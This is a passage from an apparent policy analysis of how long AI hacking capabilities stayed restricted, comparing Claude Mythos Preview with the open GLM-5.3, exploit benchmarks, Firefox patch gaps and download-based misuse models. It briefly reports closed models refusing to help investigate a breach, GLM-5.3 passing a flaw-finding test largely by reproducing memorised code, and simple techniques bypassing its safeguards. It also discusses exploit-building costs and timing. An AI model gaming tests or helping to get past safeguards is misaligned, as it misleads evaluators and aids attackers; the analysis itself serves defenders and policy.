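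Casper and colleagues object that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's protections, so all these methods can only make removing the safeguards harder. A well-funded intelligence service might hardly notice the extra work.

Like staged release and takedown, a safeguard in the weights won't stop a determined actor forever, but it can lengthen the window for intervention by delaying misuse and making it harder. It is useful if defenders can finish a patch in the time gained, or if some attackers give up. Unlike the other two, it also works on copies that the developer will never see.

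How long such a safeguard lasts depends mainly on how soon someone defeats it and shares the result. Suppose 20 groups are willing to do this, and each would need 40 months on average, with the same chance of success every month. The first success then comes after an average of two months (40 divided by 20). If only two of the groups can get the expert data they need, the average wait rises to 20 months. A defence can therefore add a lot of time by reducing the number of groups able to break it, even if it barely slows the best of them.

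That time matters little if another developer publishes an equally capable model without the safeguard. Several open models have similar hacking abilities, which grow with ordinary programming ability, so one developer's filter gains little time. Filtering is more promising in biology, because dangerous work there depends more on specialised facts that a developer can remove, and open models trail the leading closed model much further in scientific work than in programming. If the few leading open-weight developers all applied a filter, they could keep the capability out of open models for longer than any of them could alone.

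## From Claude Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3: how long a restricted capability stayed restricted

Substitutes also limit what a developer can achieve by restricting access to a closed model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, which kept its abilities from most people until someone published an adequate open substitute. If Z.AI's GLM-5.3 was that substitute, the abilities stayed restricted for 143 days.

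### From April to September

| Date in 2026 | Days since announcement | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and opens it to selected defenders |
| 16 June | 70 | Z.AI publishes the weights of GLM-5.2 |
| 14 August | 129 | Z.AI announces GLM-5.3 but holds back the weights |
| By 27 August | 142 at most | Z.AI publishes the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash |
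| 28 August | 143 | Z.AI publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 |
| 17 September | 163 | The US government's testing centre publishes its assessment |
| 29 September | 175 | Anthropic publishes its own assessment |

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). It also launched Project Glasswing, which let trusted organisations use the model to search critical software for flaws. Anthropic's assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that these organisations found more than 10,000. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a patch and users install it. Maintainers would have had to patch about 70 flaws a day to fix 10,000 before GLM-5.3's weights came out.

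The restriction was also incomplete from the start, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5, another closed model from April, was available to the public. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later tested both models with their outer safeguards switched off. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 70.5 per cent of a set of hacking puzzles and Mythos Preview solved 65.6 per cent, but Mythos Preview was clearly better at building exploits. Even so, anyone able to get round OpenAI's safeguards and willing to risk a ban had a partial substitute months before GLM-5.3.

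GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June, but it was not an adequate substitute for Mythos Preview. CAISI compared them on ExploitBench, a test based on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, then builds the most powerful exploit it can. Scores range from a few points for crashing the program to 16 for running arbitrary code. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4 per cent of the available points and Mythos Preview 57.2 per cent.

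Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 59 days after publishing GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that the company made the new model by training GLM-5.2 further on a larger and more varied set of practice tasks, some of which rewarded it for finding security flaws. In Z.AI's own tests, the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent, a bigger gain in building exploits than the company had intended. Anyone could download GLM-5.2, so a well-equipped group might have tried similar training in private. The 143 days are therefore an upper limit on how long such a group had to wait.

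Z.AI held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. A researcher at Concordia AI thought this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026).

Z.AI released the GLM-5.3 weights on the evening of 28 August, China time. *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (IT之家, 2026), published the next day, reported that Z.AI had announced them the night before, and the model's Hugging Face page was live on the 28th. noze's date of 25 August is therefore three days too early, and the commercial version without refusals appeared three days after the weights, not six. Z.AI had already published GLM-5.3-Flash by the 27th, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash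 and releases model weights* (2026).

The two-week hold accounts for about a tenth of the 143 days. The licence added little protection afterwards, because it requires a security review only from organisations that have annual revenue above $10 billion and want to offer GLM-5.3 to others as a service. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past the model's own safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts.

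### Measuring the open-closed gap

The usual way to measure the open-closed gap is to give both kinds of model the same test, find the earliest closed model that did as well as the open one, and subtract the release dates. Suppose closed models score 40 points in January, 50 in March and 70 in May. An open model released in July scores 50, so it is four months behind. If no better open model appears by September, the gap will have grown to six months, even if no new closed models are released. Estimates of the gap therefore tend to be smallest on the day of an important open release.

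In the same example, the answer changes if no earlier open model had reached even 40 points, because the July model then also ends a six-month wait for the capability that closed models had in January. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, includes such waits. Its discussion of the method explains that this is why the open model Kimi K2.5 has a gap of ten months at one point in the data, although the model itself was less than ten months behind. This way of counting suits a defender who wants to know how long a particular capability will stay out of open models.

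CAISI combines many tests into one scale with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. The method can compare models that have not all been run on the same tests. A 400-point increase on the scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if a model solves a task half the time, one rated 400 points higher should solve it ten times out of eleven.

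UK AISI's July study compared models directly on 70 narrow tasks, covering skills such as finding flaws, analysing compiled programs and attacking encryption. Eighteen of the tasks suit a technical person who knows little about security, and eight normally require ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

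The gap was wider on simulated networks. Taking over one network of about 20 computers requires 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models at cybersecurity even when new.

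UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than narrow tasks. The networks also lack active defenders, and when a model gets stuck, the result does not show whether the model lacks hacking skill or the persistence to follow a long plan. UK AISI did not optimize its setup for the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

The open models were also much cheaper. A full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 71 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs would help only with steps that V4-Pro sometimes completes.

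Estimates from other groups vary with the tests they use. The research group Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives one estimate for cybersecurity and several for general ability. In December, Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models on general benchmarks.

| Source | Published | What the tests covered | Gap |
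|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability (GLM-5.2) | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity (GLM-5.2) | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity (open models from January to September 2025) | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity (GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro) | 4 to 7 months |
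| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity (GLM-5.3) | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | About 3 months |

Part of the disagreement comes from whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, or include its answers in their training data by accident. CAISI similarly found that GLM-5.2 was competitive with other leading open models on well-known programming tests, but did significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on a private test that CAISI wrote.

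Epoch AI's October estimate of six to seven months can't show on its own whether GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview, because the answer depends on the date from which the gap is measured. Six to seven months before the weights came out was February 2026 or slightly earlier, which would put GLM-5.3 behind Mythos Preview. If the gap is instead measured from the date Epoch AI published the estimate, it reaches back to between mid-March and mid-April, a period that includes the announcement of Mythos Preview.

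These gaps can also serve as forecasts. In April 2026, someone could have added Epoch AI's three-month gap to the date of Mythos Preview and expected an open equivalent in early July, about seven weeks too early. UK AISI's figures for 2025, which it had not yet published, would have given a range from October 2026 to February 2027, and the weights of GLM-5.3 came out 40 days before that range began. UK AISI's newer estimate of four to seven months gives 7 August to 7 November, which includes the actual date. UK AISI warned that this estimate could not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that closed models had made in April. One success doesn't make the method reliable, but the forecasts that missed were off by weeks, and the method needs no download data.

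### Level on one test, well behind on another

In Z.AI's tests, GLM-5.3 had the highest score of any model on CyberGym, where models must find known flaws in source code and confirm them by triggering an error. It scored 84.5 per cent, compared with 83.8 per cent for Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview that Anthropic released in June. The CyberGym results suggest that open models had fully caught up with closed ones by August, but GLM-5.3 was still well behind on ExploitBench, where it scored 54.4 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0 per cent.

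ExploitBench is a better guide here than CyberGym. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.6 per cent on CyberGym, which put all three models within a percentage point of each other, so the test may have become too easy to distinguish between them. Finding a flaw is also only the first step in an attack, and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly because it could turn flaws into working exploits by itself.

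By that standard, GLM-5.3 was roughly level with Mythos Preview, though not with Mythos 5. The 57.2 per cent that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview is close to Z.AI's 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3, and different testers get somewhat different results even for the same model. *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (Blanco, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. So 143 days is a reasonable estimate of how long the ability to build exploits of this kind stayed restricted.

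The results depend heavily on how testers connect the model to its tools. In the first test by Japan's AI Safety Institute, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16 on ExploitBench, below GLM-5.2's 2.80. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 never submitted its code for marking in 32 of the 41 tasks. After the institute changed three settings, including whether the model could see its earlier reasoning, GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34, while GLM-5.2's rose only to 3.37. An attacker can adjust the same settings, so a low score in one setup is poor evidence that a model is safe.

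After the correction, GLM-5.3 exploited seven of the 41 flaws to run code of its choice. The test cost about $679, or less than $17 per flaw. In July, the joint British and American evaluation had found that Kimi K3 could not do this with any of the 41, while the most capable closed models averaged 20. Open models went from no successes to seven in about a month, although different institutes ran the tests.

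Government assessments lagged behind model releases. On 2 October, the Japanese institute reported that the ability to write advanced exploits had so far spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It had tested GLM-5.2, but GLM-5.3 had already been public for 35 days. The institute published new results four weeks later.

ExploitBench scores have several limitations. The benchmark runs V8 without the sandbox that isolates it from the rest of a real browser, so a model with a perfect score may still be unable to take over someone's computer. The flaws are old enough that descriptions of them may have been in a model's training data. CAISI gave GLM-5.3 about 9.8 points but counted the best of three attempts, while the Japanese institute allowed one, so their scores are not directly comparable.

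The security company Irregular found evidence that memory does affect such tests. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company's researchers planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs they examined. A model that can reproduce the original code can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions. This would help much less with finding previously unknown flaws, because those are already in the original code.

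Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen simulated multi-stage attacks based on real incidents. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Closed models had begun making similar progress eight months earlier, with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. In UK AISI's network tests, open-weight models had also lagged further behind closed models on long attacks than on single tasks. Criminals who needed a model to run an entire intrusion therefore probably had to wait longer than those who only needed help with an exploit. In November, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on some long attacks, narrowing the gap to about five months.

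### The vulnerabilities disclosed in October

In late October, people in the software industry began calling the month "Black October" after a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures, including PHP2Shell and others in the development platform GitLab. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes an exponential rise in vulnerabilities and cites a Wall Street Journal report that emergency response teams were under strain. On 29 October the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals, suspecting that hackers had stolen billions. Lambert considers this weak evidence of a new danger, since cryptocurrency companies have always suffered large thefts.

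The surge came about eight weeks after GLM-5.3's weights were released, which fits the idea that open models contributed. The model was capable enough, since Epoch AI used it to build working attacks on Firefox. Attackers were also already using open tools. The Japanese institute mentions reports of intruders running open-weight models on cloud servers they had taken over, and in August the security company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. That attack happened before GLM-5.3's weights were public, so the attackers must have used a different model.

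None of this shows that open models caused the surge. A disclosure usually means someone found a flaw and reported it, and defenders had been searching with powerful models for months. Besides the 10,000 flaws from Project Glasswing, Z.AI reported in August that its models had found more than 2,400. Companies often keep a flaw secret until a patch is ready, so a large search in spring and summer could lead to many disclosures in autumn even if no attacker had a new tool.

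Nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, according to Blanco. As with LLaMA, the lack of known cases is weak reassurance, because private use leaves few traces.

Counting flaws that attackers used before a patch existed would be more informative than counting disclosures. For example, attackers might have already used five of the 100 critical flaws that become public in a normal month. If the total rises to 300 and the number already used stays at five, defenders are probably doing most of the additional searching, but if the number already used rises to 30, attackers are finding many more too. Governments and companies keep lists of flaws with confirmed attacks, so researchers could make this comparison for the autumn of 2026.

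### Would an open Mythos in April have been bearable?

On 6 October, before the surge, Nathan Lambert, co-author of the ATOM Report on open-model adoption, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had accidentally become an open-weight model in April. His main evidence was GLM-5.3, which he thought had reached the same level. Its weights had been public for 39 days and little seemed to have changed. He expected that such a leak would have led to more security incidents, but by accelerating existing trends. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, his article *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* had compared the alarm over an open equivalent to the fears about GPT-2.

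Lambert was arguing against predictions such as one by the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained Mythos. GLM-5.3 is not a fair test of that prediction, because by the end of August defenders had been searching for flaws for 143 days with Mythos Preview and other models. If Mythos had leaked in April, attackers would have had it before defenders had found most of those 10,000 flaws. A quiet September could therefore mean that the danger was exaggerated, or that the defenders' head start had worked. Thirty-nine days is also a short time for criminals to set up an operation and carry out attacks, and for investigators to identify the tools they used.

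By 30 October, Lambert still largely stood by his argument but had grown nervous about it, and he pointed out that he was not a security expert. He now expected an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains software, and he doubted that "fine" was the right word for that. He still thought people underestimated how hard it is to turn an exploit into harm. Someone with the Firefox exploit, for example, must also get victims to visit a malicious website.

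In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) makes a broader case for wide access. He argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check software before releasing it, and that they have more to gain from AI because a skilled team can already break into almost any organisation without it. Saxe wants developers to make their best closed models widely available and watch for abuse, since he expects serious attackers to avoid a monitored service. His complaint about restrictions is supported by an incident at Hugging Face, where American models refused to help investigate a breach and the company used GLM-5.2 instead (Axios).

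Saxe accepts that stronger American open-weight models would help attackers too, but he thinks it is more dangerous for democratic countries to run Chinese models on their servers, where the models can execute commands. He does not estimate either risk. He also doubts that the United States and China could cooperate well enough to stop capabilities from spreading. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he warned that criminals could use private models to manage teams of hacking agents with nobody watching.

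Anthropic and OpenAI put more weight on that danger. Fasano and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors can do, though they agree it can also help defenders. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August that open models with such skills would probably accelerate the threat significantly. Both companies sell closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so they have a commercial interest in this view. Chmura, who writes for neither company, expected Mythos to shorten the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation, and to increase attacks on known but unpatched flaws.

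Saxe's argument is weakest for those attacks. More people and processors help defenders find flaws, but every organisation still has to install its own patches. Saxe's list of urgent repairs includes outdated software, exposed administration pages and logins that need only a password, all of which were common long before Mythos. Organisations that have left such problems unfixed for years gain little from a few months' head start unless someone makes them use it.

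The two sides disagree less about what to do next. A column in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to prepare for a time when anyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. GLM-5.3 is far too big for that, since its 753 billion parameters would need about 377 gigabytes of memory even at 4 bits each. But in August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with the best closed models within a year. If that holds for hacking, amateurs could have Mythos Preview's abilities at home by about April 2027.

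## Firefox in autumn 2026: can software be patched before open models exploit the fix?

A published fix protects the people who install it, but it also shows attackers where the flaw is. Epoch AI's *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 broke into six successive versions of Firefox, each within two days, using fixes that were public but not yet released to users.

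### How a fix reaches users

| Step | What happens | Why users are still exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Developers learn of the flaw and write a fix | Nobody has the fix yet, and someone else may find the same flaw |
| Publication | The fix enters the program's public code | Attackers can work out the flaw from the change while every user still runs the old version |
| Release | The developer ships a new version | Only people who update get the fix |
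| Installation | The browser downloads the update and restarts | The old version keeps running until the restart |

The patch gap is the time between a fix's publication and its installation. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so its fixes appear in the code before they ship. To make them harder to spot, Mozilla describes them as ordinary improvements, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026).

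This used to delay attackers a good deal, because few people could recognise a disguised fix, work out the flaw behind it and write an exploit. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites the WannaCry attack of 2017, which came 59 days after Microsoft fixed the flaw it used, and a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

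A company that keeps its source code secret avoids the period when a fix is public but the update hasn't been released. Once the update ships, though, attackers can compare the old program with the new one.

### Two experiments with AI models

In a June 2026 study, Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much faster closed models had made this work. They took 18 fixes for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, all shipped in February or March. The median time from a fix's publication to its release was 19 days. The models saw the changed code but not Mozilla's restricted bug reports, and they had no internet access. Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight of the 18 flaws, finishing the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Opus 4.8, a publicly available model that Anthropic tested with its safeguards off, built exploits for two.

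Mythos Preview also built eight exploits from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is secret, for about $2,000 each on average. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, but the model could trigger 13 of those 14. Ratings based on what human experts find difficult may therefore now mislead the people who decide which fixes to install first.

In October, Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, against the complete Firefox browser. For each version, the model received only information that was public on the day of release, and it had up to 48 hours. It succeeded against all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. The fastest success took 12 hours, and computing cost about $1,000 per version. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, mostly on preparation and early tests. None of the services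 that ran the model, including Z.AI's own, refused or intervened.

By the time a version of Firefox came out, the public source code already contained fixes meant for the next one. The model worked with what was known on release day, so even people who installed every update immediately were vulnerable. Users can shorten the last step of the patch gap by restarting their browsers promptly, but the wait between publishing a fix and releasing it is up to Mozilla.

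The six successes out of six were not independent, so they are less conclusive than they look. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which KIberblick says the model found again in every attempt. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, and Firefox 159 fixed it on 27 October. Epoch AI expects the fix to make similar attacks harder. The result therefore depended partly on a flaw that lasted through more than one release, and shipping published fixes faster would not have removed it.

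Epoch AI spent a similar amount on Google's Chrome without success. Ament and colleagues warn that this isn't strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a more capable open-weight model might succeed. They named Kimi K3.1 Pro as a candidate, and Moonshot published its weights five days later.

### Would this work outside a laboratory?

A fair objection is that both experiments left out much of what a real attack requires. Xiao and colleagues tested the JavaScript engine without the sandbox that isolates it in a real browser. Anthropic said that Firefox's layered defences would have been effective against its own earlier exploits. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that attackers must combine even flaws in the sandbox itself with other exploits to take over the browser completely.

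Epoch AI's result answers that part of the objection, since GLM-5.3 got through the whole browser and read a file on the computer. But the computer belonged to the researchers and was offline. A criminal would also have to find targets, get the exploit to them and avoid detection. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that these steps take time and resources.

The cost of preparation is another obstacle. Epoch AI wanted to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, and few such hackers have $100,000 to spend. However, most of this is a one-off expense, and spread over six versions it comes to about $17,000 each. A group that kept attacking weekly releases for a year would pay about $3,000 per version, including the computing for each attack.

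The laboratory objection is therefore a good reason to expect a delay before many criminals can do this, but it doesn't justify a long patch gap. Writing the exploit used to be the step with the fewest experts, and the models have made it much easier. There are also signs of interest outside the laboratory. KIberblick mentions that somebody scanned a security fix by a maintainer of the programming language OCaml within ten minutes. Whoever scanned it may not have meant harm, but the case shows how soon a public fix can attract attention.

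Ament and colleagues decline to say how open-weight models will affect the overall balance between attack and defence. Their experiment could not settle this because it measured only what an attacker can do with a fix. Defenders have also used similar models to find flaws, and have changed how they publish fixes.

### What defenders changed

Browser makers now release updates more often. Chipp.in's *Expect more Firefox updates in the future* reports that Mozilla began shipping small weekly updates between main releases with Firefox 151 in May. In September, Mozilla also began issuing main releases more often. TechSpot's *Firefox is switching to a faster release schedule* (2026) says a Mozilla director had called the faster schedule an "experiment". Chrome now ships weekly updates too. *Transition in September 2026* reports that Microsoft announced similarly faster updates for its Edge browser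 and for Windows security.

Nobody appears to have published a new median for Firefox's patch gap. If weekly updates cut the time between a fix's publication and its release from 19 days to seven, an attacker who needed two days to build an exploit could use it for five days before the release instead of 17. That would be a large improvement, but all six versions that GLM-5.3 defeated came out under the weekly schedule.

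Mozilla can work much faster in an emergency. After researchers demonstrated attacks on Firefox at a hacking contest in 2025, Mozilla shipped fixes on the day of the second attack. The year before, it had needed 21 hours. It would be hard to handle every fix this way. Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, reports that Mozilla says browsers still need several days of testing before release.

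Mozilla also tries to reveal less during testing. It keeps bug reports restricted until most users have updated, according to *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026). It has also gone back to withholding regression tests until the fix ships. These are small programs that check whether an old flaw has returned, and they can reveal how the flaw works. Withholding them probably helps against weaker models, but it would not have stopped Mythos Preview, which built eight exploits even though Xiao and colleagues had removed the tests from the material they gave it.

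A more ambitious plan is to schedule fixes by the layer of defence they repair. Attackers normally need one flaw to run code inside the browser and another to escape the sandbox. Suppose each layer has a public but unreleased fix on half of all days. Attackers would have hints about both layers on a quarter of all days if the two schedules were unrelated, but never if Mozilla alternated them. The plan does less against someone who already has an unpublished flaw for one layer, as GLM-5.3 did in the later tests. Mozilla had not announced a date for the change by the end of October (Antipov).

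Smaller open-source projects have fewer options, because many depend on volunteers who work together in public. A reader's comment under *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier on Security, 2026) lists some proposals for them: writing fixes in private, shipping continuously, and having the companies that deliver web traffic block attacks before users update.

AI companies have also begun to do some of the work that comes before Mozilla publishes a fix, such as confirming flaws and drafting patches, so developers can use their findings sooner. When Claude Opus 4.6 found a flaw in Firefox after 20 minutes, three Anthropic researchers confirmed it before the company filed a report with a proposed patch. In November, OpenAI gave Mozilla suggested fixes for 81 previously unknown flaws, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*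 (2026).

The clearest measured effect is on the number of fixes. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, compared with a monthly average of 21.5 in 2025, and AI had identified 271 of them (Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026)). April was exceptional, but according to Antipov, Mozilla shipped more than seven times as many security fixes from February to October as in the same period of 2025. It had started using leading closed models to find flaws that February.

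Mozilla believes that early access to these models let it find many deep flaws before attackers had comparable tools. If so, keeping Mythos Preview restricted for those months helped Firefox, at least. But this is Mozilla's own judgement, and nobody has shown that attackers now succeed against fewer Firefox users. Braun and Kerschbaumer themselves caution that counts of published vulnerabilities are not a reliable measure of security. Fixes in the public code can also give attackers hints about the flaws, so a surge of fixes can increase the risk for a few days even though it makes the browser safer in the long run. Mozilla has already found signs that GLM-5.3 can use some fixes to exploit flaws that stronger models had discovered.

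### From browsers to factories

Most software updates reach users more slowly than Firefox's do, and the surge of repairs extends well beyond browsers. Krebs on Security's *Patch Tuesday, May 2026 Edition* (2026) reports that by May, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Oracle were also fixing near-record numbers of flaws, releasing patches faster, or both. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that organisations don't install patches immediately because their staff often need to check that a patch won't crash anything, and many patches require them to take systems offline.

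The best recent figures come from a report by the telecommunications company Verizon on more than 13,000 organisations. It covers flaws that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lists because attackers are known to use them, which should make them the most urgent to fix. CyberScoop reports that organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of these flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before. The median time to fix one completely rose from 32 days to 43. That median presumably covers only completed fixes, and most of the flaws were never fully fixed, so the typical wait is longer.

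Even organisations with strong patching programmes had 60 to 70 per cent of affected systems unpatched after a week, according to CISO Platform. Neglect doesn't fully explain this, as Security Point Break (2026) reports that organisations fixed about 30 per cent more instances of flaws than the year before, but the number of instances grew by 78 per cent, from 296 million to 527 million. Verizon's data end in October 2025 (CPO Magazine), so they exclude the surge in AI-discovered flaws in 2026, which has probably made the backlog worse.

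| Who has to patch | How soon a fix arrives |
|---|---|
| Firefox after a hacking contest | Release within about a day |
| Firefox and Chrome normally | Weekly updates, plus the time until the user restarts |
| Office computers using Microsoft's automatic patching service | 90 per cent receive it within 7 days, with a forced restart on day 11 |
| Organisations in Verizon's study | Median of 43 days for flaws already in use by attackers |
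| Routers and phones | Often weeks or months |
| Industrial control systems and medical devices | Often the next fixed maintenance period, or whenever the manufacturer supplies an update |

Faster exploits affect these groups differently. Suppose attackers used to need 30 days to build an exploit after a fix became public, and now need two. A browser user who gets the fix after seven days used to have it before the exploit existed, but is now exposed for five days. An organisation that takes 43 days goes from 13 days of exposure to 41. A factory that can stop its machines for updates only once a year goes from as many as 335 days to 363, a proportionally small increase.

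The factory's owners have more reason to worry about how many people can now write the exploit. Even when an expert needed a month to write it, they could not have patched in time, and they relied partly on experts being scarce. Xiao and colleagues recommend writing critical software in programming languages that rule out common kinds of flaws, and adding protections that block whole classes of exploit. These changes will take years to reach industrial equipment already installed. Until then, its owners can protect it better by keeping it off the internet than by waiting for patches.

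## Calculating the time left: what an adoption curve can and cannot supply

A patch has to reach users before someone attacks them with a capable model. Download counts can help estimate when a capable misuser will have an open-weight model, but only if combined with the share of downloads that goes to such people, which is unmeasured. Trying a few values for that share shows which countermeasures an adoption curve can help time.

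### The first capable misuser

Suppose each download independently has a chance p of going to a capable misuser. The chance that none of the first D downloads does is (1 − p)^D, which is very close to exp(−pD) when p is small. The chance that at least one capable misuser has the model by time t is therefore

1 − exp(−p × D(t))

where D(t) is the adoption curve. The download counts below are the tenth-place totals that Lambert and Brand use as a yardstick for models with 1 to 5 billion parameters. The totals for days 90 and 180 follow from their figures for DeepSeek OCR. All three values of p are invented.

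| Days since release | Downloads | Share of the 180-day total | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 100,000 | p = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 24,000 | 0.3% | 91% | 21% | 2% |
| 14 | 84,000 | 0.9% | over 99% | 57% | 8% |
| 30 | 500,000 | 5% | over 99% | 99% | 39% |
| 90 | 3.4 million | 36% | over 99% | over 99% | 97% |
| 180 | 9.3 million | 100% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

If p is 1 in 100,000, a capable misuser is more likely than not to have the model by about day 12. A tenfold error in p moves that date by only a few weeks. It comes within the first few days if p is ten times larger, and at about five weeks if p is ten times smaller.

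Download counts include repeat downloads by the same person, and correcting for this has the same effect as lowering p. If only one download in ten came from a new person, the figures for a p of 1 in 100,000 would fall to those for 1 in a million. An error in the other direction is also likely, because capable misusers don't download at random times. Someone who has been waiting for a famous model may download it within an hour of its release.

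A better forecast of later downloads would hardly change these answers. The published forecast for DeepSeek-R1 was at least 119 times too high, but if p is 1 in 100,000, the actual number of downloads was still large enough to make it practically certain that at least one capable misuser had downloaded the model.

### Casual misuse leaves more time

By day 14 in the table, there is a 57 per cent chance that a capable misuser has the model, but less than 1 per cent of the first half-year's downloads have happened. The curve has not flattened by day 180, and it rises by about 65,000 downloads a day from the third month to the sixth. Downloads of some models slow sooner. Kimi K2 Thinking had 1.1 million downloads in its first 90 days and only about 300,000 in the next 90.

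Suppose casual misusers make up a constant share of downloads, and removing the model from its hub would deter 60 per cent of those who had not yet downloaded it. Removal on day 14 would then prevent 59 per cent of casual misusers from getting the model in the first half-year, compared with 57 per cent for removal on day 30 and 38 per cent on day 90. If p is 1 in 100,000, removal on day 14 has a 43 per cent chance of coming before the first capable misuser downloads the model. On day 30 the chance is below 1 per cent, even if removal makes the model impossible to find.

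The calculation for casual misuse doesn't require the number of casual misusers, because their share of downloads cancels out if it stays roughly constant. An adoption curve is therefore much more useful for timing a takedown against casual misusers than for predicting when the first capable misuser will appear. But if later downloads come increasingly from automated software, the curve overstates how much casual misuse remains to be prevented.

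### A race between defenders and substitutes

While a developer restricts a model, there are no public downloads to count. The formula from Commey that gave the odds for GPT-2's staged release treats this period as a race between defenders and adversaries. Defenders deploy protection at a rate μ, adversaries obtain a substitute at a rate λ, and the developer publishes the model after a time τ. Both rates are constant, so a side that hasn't yet finished has the same chance of finishing tomorrow however long it has been trying.

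The chance that the defenders finish during a short interval dt around time t is μe^(−μt) dt. The chance that the adversaries still have no substitute at that time is e^(−λt). If the two are independent, multiplying them and adding up over the whole window gives

∫₀^τ μe^(−(μ + λ)t) dt = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

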